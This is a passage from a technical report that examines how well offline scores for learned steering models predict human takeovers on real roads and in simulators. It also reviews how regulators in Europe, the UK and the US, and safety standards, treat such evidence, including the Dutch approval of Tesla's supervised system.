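SafeDrive is the clearest exception, ranking third by PDM score but fifth by driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its cautious driving, which they say loses points in Bench2Drive for being slow. Their own data do not fit this explanation well. SafeDrive's progress score in NAVSIM is the third highest of the eight, above those of Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both rank above it in Bench2Drive. They also say that the scoring rules used for this table report slow driving separately and do not deduct points for it from the driving score.

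Among the parts of the PDM score, progress had the highest rank correlation with the driving score, at 0.83. The correlation for the collision part was only 0.45, largely because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 per cent on it. Even within that narrow range, the worst planner's shortfall from 100 was more than four times the best planner's. A ranking by driving score can therefore hide a difference in collisions that would matter a great deal on a real road.

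Guan and colleagues treat such scores as proxy evidence and recommend reporting at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which traffic reacts. The results so far support that caution. When Aich and colleagues calculated the PDM score for their TransFuser variants in CARLA, it predicted driving performance less well than it had in nuPlan, and less well than their own measure. The planners that Wang and colleagues compared span several years of progress and differ widely in quality, so they are easier to rank than 82 variants of one design.

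## What comparisons on real vehicles found

Few groups have published results for the same models both on recordings and in a real car. Tampuu and colleagues at Tartu say they were the first to study how the two results correlate on a real car. In their tests, models with smaller steering errors on recordings needed fewer takeovers. But much of this correlation comes from eight drives in which a wrong setting or a moved sensor gave the models faulty images, and the evidence from drives with correct images is much weaker. A later study by comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, found that the model with the smallest error on recordings failed most of its tests when it had to steer.

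### Seventeen drives on a rally road

The Tartu test car was a Lexus RX 450h that a computer could steer. It drove the 4.3 km rally road described earlier in both directions, at 80 per cent of human speed. A safety driver took over when they perceived danger. The team left out takeovers at junctions, because the models had only learned to follow a road. It also left out takeovers for oncoming cars, because the safety driver had to take over every time one approached.

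The team planned to test in autumn and winter but had to add a session in May 2022. In November, a missing software setting had swapped red and blue in the camera images. The camera models could still drive, but poorly. The team repeated these tests with correct colours in May, but by then the laser scanner (LiDAR) had moved from the centre of the roof to the front. This changed the viewpoint of the LiDAR images, and the models that used them drove badly even after the team adjusted the images.

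Tampuu and colleagues included these faulty drives in their comparison, for a total of 17 drives by eight networks. For each drive, they also ran the network on recordings of people driving the same road in a similar season, with the same fault, if any, in the images. The table groups their results.

| Images | Drives | Mean steering error on recordings | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
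| LiDAR, original position | 5 | 4.0 to 6.1 degrees | 2.8 km or more |
| Camera, correct colours | 4 | 6.0 to 6.7 degrees | 1.2 to 4.2 km |
| Camera, red and blue swapped | 4 | 6.9 to 7.5 degrees | 0.7 to 1.2 km |
| LiDAR, moved | 4 | 7.5 to 9.6 degrees | 0.25 to 0.6 km |

All eight drives with faulty images had a mean error above 6.8 degrees, and all nine with correct images had a mean error below that. The faulty drives also had the eight shortest distances per intervention. With a limit of 6.8 degrees, a tester could have rejected every faulty drive without a road test.

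Tests on recorded drives would have revealed the swapped colours only if the recordings contained the same fault. The software running in the car caused the swap. Testers who didn't know about the mistake would have scored the camera models on correctly coloured recordings, seen normal scores, and discovered the fault on the road.

None of the 17 drives was at night or in snow. The team recorded human drives in winter for scoring the models, but its published list has no offline scores for the winter tests, so we can't tell whether such scores would have predicted the sharp rise in takeovers on snow.

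### How strong the correlation is

Over the 17 drives, the mean steering error had a correlation of −0.76 with distance per intervention, so larger errors went with shorter distances. The team also measured the whiteness of the steering, which is high when a model's output jumps about from one image to the next:

W = √( (1/D) Σᵢ (δPᵢ / δt)² )

Here δPᵢ is the change in the predicted steering angle between two images, δt the time between them and D the number of images. Whiteness measured on recordings had a correlation of −0.72 with distance per intervention. The team combined whiteness and steering error by converting each into standard deviations from its own average and adding them. The combined score had a correlation of −0.82, but its advantage over steering error alone was not statistically significant. The 2023 journal version of the study gives the same coefficients as the 2022 preprint.

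We can recalculate the correlations from the team's published list using takeovers per kilometre, which is the better measure when some drives have no takeovers. The correlations are now positive because larger errors go with more takeovers.

| Measure on recordings | Correlation with distance per intervention | Correlation with takeovers per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steering error | −0.76 | 0.91 |
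| Whiteness | −0.72 | 0.56 |
| Both combined | −0.82 | 0.81 |

Steering error now predicts much better than whiteness, and adding whiteness makes the prediction worse. Distance per intervention exaggerates differences between good drives, because going from two takeovers to none raises it from 4.2 km to 10 km, the value the team assigned to drives without takeovers. Takeovers per kilometre gives more influence to the worst drives. Rank correlation, which favours neither the best nor the worst drives, is also 0.91 for steering error. The published −0.76 therefore probably understates how well steering error ordered these 17 drives.

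Some of the difference in whiteness between the two kinds of model may also come from the sensors' frame rates. The team calculated whiteness with 0.1 seconds between LiDAR images and 0.033 seconds between camera images. If a model's output jumps by 2 degrees from each image to the next, its whiteness is 20 degrees per second with the LiDAR and about 60 with the camera.

Neither version of the study counts errors beyond a margin. We can estimate what such a count would look like if we assume that the errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are common and larger ones become steadily rarer. The share of frames beyond a margin m is then

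e<sup>−m / MAE</sup>

This puts the steering error above a 5-degree margin in 29 per cent of frames for the drive with the smallest mean error (4.0 degrees), 44 per cent for a mean error of 6.05 degrees and 60 per cent for the drive with the largest (9.6 degrees). The margin count would rank the drives in the same order as the mean error. But real models may differ in how often they make large errors, and the two rankings could then differ, as they did in the ten-frame example.

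### Why the range of models matters

A correlation coefficient depends on how different the tested models are, as well as on how well the score predicts driving. Suppose the distance per intervention falls by b kilometres for each extra degree of steering error. Let s be the standard deviation of the models' steering errors, and e the standard deviation of the scatter around this trend. The size of the correlation is then

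|r| = bs / √( b²s² + e² )

For the 17 Tartu drives, b is about 1.9 km, s about 1.2 degrees and e about 2.0 km, which gives a correlation of 0.76. If the same trend and scatter applied to a group of models whose errors had a standard deviation of only 0.33 degrees, the correlation would be 0.31. The trend per degree of error would be the same, but the models' errors would differ too little for the score to separate the models.

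The faulty images widened the range in the Tartu study by accident. Without those eight drives, the correlation with distance per intervention is almost as strong, at −0.71, but it depends heavily on one drive by a LiDAR network that had trained on human drives of the test road. The team calculated this network's error of 4.0 degrees on the same recordings. Errors are usually lower on training data than on new data, so this score isn't comparable with the others. Without this drive as well, the correlation among the remaining eight is −0.42. The formula predicted a similar drop, given that their errors have a standard deviation of 0.33 degrees.

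The correlation with takeovers per kilometre for the same eight drives is a more encouraging 0.69, but eight drives are too few to distinguish either value from zero at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 0.69 also depends largely on two camera models that had the highest errors of the eight and needed four and seven takeovers.

Developers usually choose between models as similar as these. The team trained each main design three times, which gave three slightly different networks.

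| Network | Mean steering error on recordings | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR 1 | 5.93 degrees | 2 |
| LiDAR 2 | 6.05 degrees | 2 in one test, 0 in another |
| LiDAR 3 | 5.88 degrees | 3 |
| Camera 1 | 6.26 degrees | 2 |
| Camera 2 | 6.72 degrees | 4 |
| Camera 3 | 6.68 degrees | 7 |

Among the LiDAR networks, the one with the smallest error needed the most takeovers, while among the camera networks, the one with the smallest error needed the fewest. The LiDAR networks' errors differ by less than 0.2 degrees, and the takeover counts are so low that chance could have produced either order. A developer could use the recordings to reject a model with an error of 9 degrees, but they would help little in choosing among these three LiDAR networks.

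### Comparing Tartu with the simulator

In the simulated towns of Codevilla and colleagues, mean absolute error had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of trips completed, compared with 0.76 on real roads at Tartu. The two studies differ in several ways that affect the coefficient, so the higher figure at Tartu does not show that recordings predict driving better on real roads than in a simulator.

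Codevilla and colleagues excluded the half of their models with the worst offline scores, which narrowed the range of scores. If we similarly keep only the nine Tartu drives with the smallest errors, we keep exactly the nine with correct images. The correlation across those drives is −0.71, or −0.42 if we exclude the network that had trained on the recordings used to score it.

The Tartu task was also simpler. Models in the simulated towns had to turn at junctions and share the road with traffic, whereas the Tartu count excluded takeovers at junctions or because of other cars. This removes several of the reasons steering errors and takeovers can correlate poorly. The remaining takeovers mostly depend on whether the model can stay on the road, which steering error measures fairly directly.

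The Tartu recordings also came from the same 4.3 km of road as the driving test and from a similar season. The team assumed that summer recordings would contain no information about driving in winter. Scoring the models on one road and driving them on another would probably produce a weaker correlation.

With only 17 drives, the coefficient is uncertain and could be stronger or weaker than the true value. Treating the drives as independent gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.44 to −0.91. They are not fully independent because only eight networks produced them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

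The team's choice to assign 10 km to the two drives without takeovers did not inflate the correlation. Without those drives, the correlation is −0.78, slightly stronger than the published figure. If the team had assigned them 20 km, it would have been −0.66.

### Distance from the human's path

The Tartu team also used a satellite receiver accurate to within centimetres to measure how far the car was from the path a human had driven on the same road. The share of time the car spent more than a metre from that path had a correlation of only −0.06 with distance per intervention and 0.32 with interventions per kilometre. We might expect a stronger link, since NVIDIA's simulator counts an intervention when the car is one metre from the lane centre.

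| Drive | Time more than 1 m from the human's path | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 3, May | 0.66% | 7 |
| LiDAR 1, snow | 0.94% | 19 |
| LiDAR 2, November | 0.98% | 2 |
| LiDAR trained on the test road, November | 4.38% | 0 |
| LiDAR using only the brightness of the reflections | 7.02% | 2 |

Some of these results are easy to explain. A car can be a metre from the human's path and still be safe on a wide road, for example if it takes a bend on a tighter line, but on a narrow road half a metre may be enough to put a wheel in the ditch. Safety drivers also have to act before the car leaves the road. If a model steers towards the verge and the driver takes over when the car is 60 cm off the human's path, the log records a takeover but no time beyond one metre. The drivers' interventions therefore make bad models look better on this measure.

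The average distance from the human's path is affected in the same way. Over the 17 drives it ranged only from 22 to 29 cm, while the distance per intervention ranged from 250 m to 10 km, and the correlation between the two was −0.56. The Tartu result shows that time spent more than a metre from a human's path can't replace a count of takeovers in a supervised road test. It doesn't show that NVIDIA's one-metre rule is wrong, because in a simulator nobody takes over before the car reaches the limit.

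Smoothness on the road was a better guide to interventions. The whiteness of the wheels' actual movements had a correlation of −0.67 with distance per intervention, the strongest of the road measures. The team noticed during the tests that jerky steering often seemed to come just before a takeover, and suggests that a model steers inconsistently when its predictions are uncertain. But the figures are averages over several kilometres, so they can't show whether a jump in the steering would warn a driver in time. Smooth steering also isn't necessarily good, because a model that always outputs the same angle has a whiteness of zero.

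### Smoother models that did not drive better

The Tartu group tested steering again in September 2022 for *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*. The basic energy-based model steered very jerkily, so the researchers tried two ways to make its steering smoother. One trained the model to give similar scores to the candidate steering angles in successive images, and the other gave it partial credit for angles within a few degrees of the human's.

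| Model | Whiteness of steering commands on the road | Takeovers per run |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | 166 degrees/s | 2.3 |
| Energy-based, smoothed over time | 111 degrees/s | 3.3 |
| Energy-based, partial credit for near misses | 57 degrees/s | 4.7 |
| Regression | 49 degrees/s | 1.7 |
| Classification | 211 degrees/s | 3.0 |
| Mixture density | 35 degrees/s | 3.7 |

Both remedies made the commands smoother, but neither reduced the number of takeovers. Across all six models, the correlation between whiteness and takeovers was about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. One reason may be that the steering motors already smooth out rapid changes, so steadier commands didn't make the front wheels move more smoothly. Among the energy-based versions, a developer choosing the lowest whiteness would have picked the one with the most takeovers, though the takeover counts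 are too small to show that the smoother models drove worse.

The researchers ran each model four times and discarded its worst run, to allow for unusual weather or differences between safety drivers. This improves a model's average most when its results vary a lot. The classification model needed one, seven and one takeovers in its three remaining runs. If the worst run was the one with the most takeovers, the discarded run had at least seven, and the average over all four would be at least 4.0 instead of 3.0.

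The regression model had the fewest takeovers, but it tended to swerve slightly towards side roads where they joined the main road. The researchers looked at three such places in each of three runs. Counting a slight swerve as half, they found that the regression model swerved 89 per cent of the time, compared with 33 to 66 per cent for the others. They explain that a model with a single output tends to average the options, so if human drivers sometimes turned off, it steers a little towards the turning. On a recording of a human driving straight on, each swerve would appear as a steering error, but on the road the swerves were usually too slight to cause a takeover.

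This study can't confirm the earlier correlation, because it doesn't give each model's steering error on recordings.

### When the lowest error comes from the worst driver

The Tartu team also installed comma.ai's driver-assistance device in its car and tried it on the rally road. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Tampuu and colleagues say it failed to take most of the turns, apparently because it did not detect the road edges in narrow, sharp bends. They add that the device was not designed for such roads and keeps its lane very well on roads between cities. A takeover rate measured on one kind of road may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

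In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma.ai compared three models for openpilot. All three used camera images to choose how sharply the car should turn, and they differed mainly in how they were trained. One learned only from recordings of human driving, as the Tartu models did. The other two trained in a simulator, where their steering determined which images they received next.

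The training in the simulator works like DAgger, but with software instead of a person supplying the correct steering:

1. The simulator starts from a recorded drive, and the model steers.
2. A separate planning network, which also receives images from later in the recording, works out how to get from the car's present position to where the human ended up.
3. The model learns to copy the planner's action, using only the images it has had so far.

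Because the planner has the end of the recording, it can steer back to the human's path even when the model has drifted from it. One of the two models practised in a simulator that shifts recorded images to the car's new position, and the other in one that generates the images with a world model. Like NVIDIA, Goff and colleagues found that a model can learn to steer from the distortions in shifted images. To discourage this, they limited how much information the image-processing part of the network could pass on.

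They then ran all three models on 1,500 recordings held out from training and in a simulator with artificial roads. The driving tests started the car slightly off its normal position and checked whether the model settled into its lane or completed a lane change. The table also includes data from openpilot users for the two models that comma.ai released.

| | Trained on recordings only | Practised with shifted images | Practised with generated images |
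|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Lane-keeping tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Trips by users | – | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of time switched on | – | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance switched on | – | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The model trained on recordings had the smallest error on recordings but was by far the worst at steering. The gap of 5 to 24 passes in the lane-keeping tests is much too large to be chance. Covariate shift probably explains it, because every lane-keeping test began away from the usual position and the recordings contained few examples of returning to it. The other two models had been trained to recover, which helped them in the simulator but not on recordings, where the human had already kept the car in the right place.

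This result seems to contradict the first Tartu study, but the Tartu networks all learned by imitation from much the same recordings, so a larger error usually meant that a network interpreted the road less accurately. The openpilot models learned by different methods, one of which taught recovery from mistakes, a skill that recordings don't test. Steering error may therefore be useful for comparing versions of one design, but it can be badly misleading when a change in training affects how well the model recovers.

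The closed-loop tests also don't show how often a human would need to take over from any of these models in traffic. They covered only steering, on artificial roads, and checked for the skill that the two successful models had practised.

### What 87,000 trips can show

The field data cover about 87,000 trips by 500 users over roughly two months, and few academic tests are nearly as large. Both released models worked well enough that people left them switched on for about half the distance they drove.

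Goff and colleagues chose to measure the share of time and distance driven with the system on because drivers of a Level 2 system are expected to switch it off regularly. This share does not show how many times drivers took over. If the system is on for 18 minutes of an hour's drive, the share of time is 30 per cent whether the driver used it for one uninterrupted stretch and switched it off at their exit or took over 20 times because it steered badly.

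The share also depends on where people choose to use the system. Both models were on for a much larger share of the distance than of the time. Based on the published figures, the cars' average speed with the system on was about two and a half times their average speed with it off. People were evidently using it mainly on faster roads, so the data provide little evidence about how the models handle slow streets, where drivers mostly did the steering themselves.

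The model trained with generated images had the larger error on recordings, yet users kept it on slightly more. This isn't evidence that a larger error is better, because the paper doesn't explain how comma.ai divided the two models among users. The difference in use could come from the routes, the season or a few people who drove a lot. In addition, a separate, conventional system controlled the speed, and its behaviour may have affected when people switched everything off.

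There are no field data for the model that learned only from recordings. The study compares the model's offline score with its performance in a simulator, not with takeovers on the road. Giving customers a model that failed 19 of 24 lane-keeping tests would have been hard to justify, but without field data, the strongest evidence against the offline score still comes from simulation.

### The same network in different hardware

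A takeover rate depends on the hardware as well as the network. Müller and Koltun showed this on a small scale in their OpenBot study by running the same network on several phones and robot bodies. For each combination, the robot had to drive through office corridors and turn at junctions over 18 short segments.

| Phone carrying the same network | Images processed per second | Segments completed |
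|---|---|---|
| Huawei P30 Pro | 51 | 94% |
| Xiaomi Mi9 (used for training) | 47 | 89% |
| Xiaomi Poco F1 | 26 | 72% |
| Samsung Note 8 | 19 | 67% |

The network would get the same score on a fixed set of recordings in every row. The slower phones did worse when driving the robot, which Müller and Koltun attribute to the phones being unable to run the network in real time. They also found that camera position affected how the robot drove. With only 18 segments per phone, the gap between 89 and 67 per cent could be due to chance, but a delay between image and steering would be expected to make the driving worse.

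The robot bodies differed too. Their cheap motors made most of them pull slightly to the left or right. In another test on a harder route, a network trained on data from one body swayed from side to side and sometimes collided when it drove an unfamiliar body. A network trained on the same amount of data from three bodies had no collisions on the unfamiliar body.

Müller and Koltun found their two looser offline measures more reliable than the usual training loss, though still weak predictors of driving performance. They don't report the scores behind this judgement, so we can't compare it with the Tartu coefficients. Their slow corridor robot is also very different from a car.

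Full-size cars have similar limits. In the Tartu tests of September 2022, the camera took 30 images a second but the software could process only about 12, so it skipped the rest. At 40 km/h, the car travelled almost a metre between steering commands. The same network on a faster computer could correct the car's course more often.

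## What the discrepancy means for certification

European, British and American regulators mainly ask for tests in which the automated system drives, an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, and reports from cars already in use. None of their main rules on automated driving limits how far a model's steering may differ from a human's on recorded drives or sets a maximum rate of human takeovers. Manufacturers may submit either number as supporting evidence, so assessors still have to decide how strong that evidence is.

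### What regulators ask for

| Rules | What they cover | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Lane keeping with a driver who takes over on request | Track and road tests, audit |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance under constant supervision | Audit, track and road tests, reports from use |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Scenario tests, audit, reports from use |
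| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems, including driverless ones | Safety case, audit, tests, monitoring after launch |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles | Assessment against published safety principles |
| US federal law | All cars | The manufacturer's own certification, crash reports |
| California | Automated cars from Level 3 | Test miles in stages, safety case, reports from use |

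UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver looks at something else. In its lane-keeping test, the system steers for at least five minutes, at various speeds and on various curves, while a vehicle ahead swerves within the lane or another drives close alongside. Testers can see whether the car crosses a line, so they don't need to compare its steering angle with a human's. The car also has to record each time the driver overrides the system. These records help investigators work out whether the driver or the system was in control before a crash, but the regulation sets no limit on the number of overrides.

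*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), covers supervised steering models. Manufacturers may add virtual tests to the required evidence if they show that the simulation is credible. They must then report at least once a year on the distance driven with the system active, on collisions that injured someone or set off an airbag, and on how often the system switched itself off. They need not report how often drivers took over, although an authority can agree additional figures with the manufacturer. If a model steers confidently towards the verge and the driver corrects it, the event does not appear in any of the required figures, because the system has not switched itself off and nobody has crashed.

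EU Regulation 2022/1426 leaves the manufacturer to set and justify its own acceptance criterion, and gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a guide. At an average speed of 40 km/h, this is one death per 400 million km. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 1.2 billion km without a death. Manufacturers therefore have to base their case on scenario tests, simulation and the quality of their safety management.

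The UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but it is not yet in force. According to the notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it will become binding after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The forum also adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

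Both texts rest on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft of the global regulation did not set a single performance figure as a pass mark. Manufacturers will have to use credible simulation, track tests and real driving, and keep monitoring their cars after launch, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

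The UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A margin count also compares a model with a human, but it measures how closely the model's steering matches the driver's, so a model that perfectly copied a careless driver would have no misses.

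American federal law does not require government approval before a car is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards, none of which tests how well an automated system steers. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports and can order a recall if it finds a defect.

California requires permits, and a company must first test with a safety driver and then without one, completing 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles also reviews the company's safety case and may consult outside experts (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Robotaxi companies must separately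 meet the requirements of the state's utilities commission, which the new rules don't change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

Fifty thousand miles is enough to reveal frequent problems. If a particular failure never occurs in that distance, we can be 95 per cent confident that it happens less than about once per 17,000 miles. At the human death rate that RAND used, we would expect 0.0005 deaths in 50,000 miles, so the department learns nothing about fatal crashes from the requirement.

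### What safety standards ask of a metric

Under the standards they follow, developers can choose almost any metric for a safety case, but they are expected to justify their choice.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, sets no pass mark for driving and no minimum mileage. Developers are supposed to tie their measurements to the claims in the safety case, and such a measurement is called a safety performance indicator. If the claim is that the car stays at least 30 cm from the lane edge, the indicator could be how many times per 1,000 km the car comes closer, with a limit fixed beforehand. If the count exceeds the limit, something in the argument is wrong and the developer has to find out what.

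Mean steering error would be poor evidence for this claim, because a small error that persists can take a car out of its lane. A takeover count would be better but still indirect, because drivers also take over for other reasons.

ISO 26262, the main standard on malfunctions in vehicle electronics, rates each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it, and whether people can control it. It classes a hazard as simply controllable if at least 99 per cent of drivers can avoid the harm, and as normally controllable if at least 90 per cent can. An intervention rate does not measure this ability, because it counts how often somebody had to take over.

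Small studies can't establish such percentages. In the BMW study of steering drifts in Phoenix, all 20 participants brought the car back. But even if only 86 per cent of drivers could do so, all the drivers in a group of 20 would succeed about one time in twenty. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of drivers can do so, researchers would need 299 participants and no failures.

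ISO 21448, the standard for functions that work as designed but not well enough, requires developers to define an acceptable level of risk and derive their test targets from it. By this reasoning, developers have to base a steering margin on how far the car may safely drift at a given speed, and could not justify a margin of five degrees just by citing an earlier paper that used it.

### A supervised system approved in the Netherlands

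In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Europe's first approval for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla describes the core of the system as a neural network that learned to imitate safe human driving, so it is similar to the models in this report. The driver must watch the road and remains legally responsible.

The system did not fit Regulation 171, so Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer shows equivalent safety. Tesla's published summary of its evidence, *Article 39*, lists five exemption requests. For example, Tesla wanted the car to start manoeuvres by itself and sometimes to exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

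The electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026) reports a test programme of 1.6 million km on European roads, 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers on board. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority and over 3,000 hours of testing. RDW's specialists also checked Tesla's statistics and compared test cars using the system in Europe with recent Teslas without it. RDW now requires monthly reports instead of yearly ones.

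RDW says it based its approval on its own tests, the comparison of vehicles and the close monitoring of drivers. Its explanation gives neither a takeover rate nor an error score on recordings, though RDW says it can't publish commercially sensitive details. Going by this public account, the number of takeovers did not decide the approval.

Tesla does cite fewer disengagements, together with fewer minor collisions, as supporting evidence that the system is becoming safer and that drivers are becoming more comfortable with it. These are different explanations, because drivers who trust a system more will take over less often even if the system hasn't changed. The introduction to Regulation 171 warns that drivers tend to supervise a good system less closely.

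Tesla's main evidence is collision rates. From January to October 2025, North American Teslas with the system switched on had 0.20 major collisions per million miles, while manually driven Teslas with automatic braking and other safety features had 0.51. The system's rate was 61 per cent lower, but drivers used it more on highways, which made up 63 per cent of its miles and 46 per cent of manual miles. Applying the system's collision rate on each type of road to the manual drivers' mix of roads reduces the difference to 48 per cent.

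Tesla avoids this problem by reporting each type of road separately. It acknowledges that it couldn't adjust for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation, and that its figures are associations, not causal estimates. The figures also measure the system together with a supervising human, so they are appropriate for approving a supervised system but not for removing the driver.

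The European evidence is thinner. Tesla reports no collisions due to the system's performance in 793,000 miles driven by its engineering fleet. Manually driven Teslas in Europe average about 0.2 major collisions over that distance, so a fleet with the same collision rate would have about a four in five chance of having none. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests of single situations, such as a roundabout or a crosswalk, in six European cities. The system passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 roundabout tests. It did not pass about 77, though Tesla recorded no safety-critical event among them.

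Use by customers may soon be more informative. By June, almost 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million km with no "relevant incidents", according to RDW. Manually driven Teslas would have had three or four major collisions over that distance, and the probability of having none by chance is less than one in twenty. This would be good evidence if "relevant" covers all major collisions, but RDW does not define the term. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* raises the question of what the other incidents were.

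In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked RDW to publish its evidence and explain how it had assessed overreliance after days, weeks and months of use. American investigators had just concluded that overreliance on driver assistance contributed to two fatal crashes. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) quotes the council's spokesman, who wants Tesla to give its data to a university for independent verification.

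EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. A committee of national experts is due to consider the request on 15 December 2026, after two postponements, according to Grassi in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre encore*. A rejection would also end the national approvals.

### Rejecting a model is easier than passing one

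The studies above support rejecting a model if its offline error is large. At Tartu, a limit on steering error would have rejected every drive with faulty images. In the simulated tests by Ul Haq and colleagues, almost all runs with a large offline error failed when the model steered, but so did most runs with a small error.

Even a large steering error can come from a timing fault in the recording or a different but safe path, so a certifier who rejects a model should give the developer a chance to show this. A wrongly rejected model usually only has to be retested.

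Suppose a certifier uses the same score to pass models and 100 candidates apply. Twenty of them are unsafe, meaning they need at least one takeover per 100 km. The certifier runs all of them on the same recordings and passes those whose steering error exceeds 5 degrees in a small enough share of frames. The result depends on how strict the limit is and how closely this share follows the takeover rate. The table assumes that both measures are normally distributed.

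| Models that the limit lets through | Unsafe among them if the correlation is 0.4 | Unsafe among them if the correlation is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12.4 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.4 is about what Codevilla and colleagues found for squared error with a front camera, and 0.7 is close to the best result in the study by Aich and colleagues. With the higher correlation and the middle limit, the proportion of unsafe models falls from 20 per cent before screening to about 4 per cent among the models that pass. A developer would find that useful, even though the screen also rejects 32 of the 80 safe models. But a certifier using it would approve two unsafe designs, either of which could go into many thousands of cars.

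The assumptions behind the last row fail when developers know the test, so the row is less reassuring than it looks. A company will try many versions and submit the one with the best score, which may come from luck or a shortcut. In 2019, for example, NVIDIA selected networks that had learned to exploit its simulator. At comma.ai, the model with the lowest error on recordings was the worst at keeping its lane. A certifier would see such cases more often than the bell curve predicts.

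The screen works much better as the first stage of a longer test. Suppose the 50 models that pass the middle limit each drive 300 km on the road, and the certifier approves only those that need no takeover. An unsafe model has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing this road test, so on average about 0.1 unsafe models would be approved. Without the screen, the testers would have to drive 30,000 km instead of 15,000, and on average up to one unsafe model would be approved.

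This road test also fails many good models. A model that needs a takeover every 300 km on average, a third of the permitted rate, would fail 63 per cent of the time. Longer tests that allow a few takeovers are fairer, provided the testers fix the distance and the permitted number of takeovers beforehand.

### When an offline measure could count as evidence

An assessor could give an offline score more weight if somebody had measured how well it predicts takeovers for the same family of models, on similar roads and at similar speeds. The Tartu result applies to networks that imitate human steering on narrow gravel roads at moderate speeds, so it would not support a claim about a network trained in a simulator and driving on a motorway.

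A correlation between steering-error counts and human interventions is a weak basis for certification if it comes from only a handful of models. For a correlation of 0.8, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.95 with ten models, and still 0.62 to 0.90 with thirty.

The certifier also needs to know what share of unsafe models the screen would miss, which the correlation doesn't directly give. If a trial includes 20 models that are unsafe on the road and the screen catches them all, it could still miss up to 14 per cent of such models in future. To show that it misses fewer than 5 per cent, the trial would need 59 unsafe models and no misses. The Tartu comparison used eight networks in total. A road trial with 59 unsafe models seems very unlikely, so offline measures will probably remain supporting evidence.

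The assessor should choose the margin and the recordings before seeing any scores, and should keep the recordings secret. Suppose a developer can test 100 equally good versions on the recordings, and their margin counts vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The version that scores best will look about 1.25 points better than it is, an advantage that will disappear on new recordings.

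How the images reach the network also matters. The Tartu team's swapped colours came from software in the car, so a test on clean recordings would have missed them. An assessor can check for such faults by running the recorded images through the car's own computer and software. This would also show whether the network processes images as fast as the camera supplies them.

After retraining a model, the developer needs to check again how its score relates to its driving on the road. If the developer has added data but kept the same training method, a short blind road test of the old and new versions could be enough. If the method has changed, as it did between comma.ai's models, the earlier comparison of scores and driving no longer applies, and the developer has to redo it from the start.

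### Takeover rates and what publishing them does

A takeover rate applies to one version of the model, one set of roads, one counting rule and a particular group of safety drivers. A certifier who keeps the roads, counting rule and drivers constant can use the rate to compare two versions, or to reject a model that needs help every few kilometres. But the rate measures the driver and the model together, so it can't show how the model would drive alone.

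Publishing takeover rates rewards companies whose safety drivers wait before taking over, even when waiting causes crashes. Suppose a model gets into 20 worrying situations in 10,000 km. If the safety driver takes over immediately each time, the company records one takeover per 500 km and no crashes. The company then tells its drivers to wait another second. The model recovers by itself in 12 of the situations and the drivers take over in the other 8, so the published figure improves to one takeover per 1,250 km. If one in 50 of these delayed takeovers comes too late to prevent a crash, there will be a crash about every 62,500 km.

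Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. A test driver whose manager praises quiet drives will learn to wait.

California's new reports reduce this pressure because a precautionary takeover no longer counts, but they give companies a reason to describe a takeover as precautionary when a failure may have caused it. The new reports on hard braking have a similar weakness, because they omit a car that brakes at 4.9 metres per second squared, just under the threshold, even if it should have braked harder.

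An authority can weaken these incentives by collecting the raw logs itself and reviewing a random sample of video, including stretches without a takeover. Reviewers can then also count the moments when the driver should have acted and didn't, which gives drivers less reason to wait.

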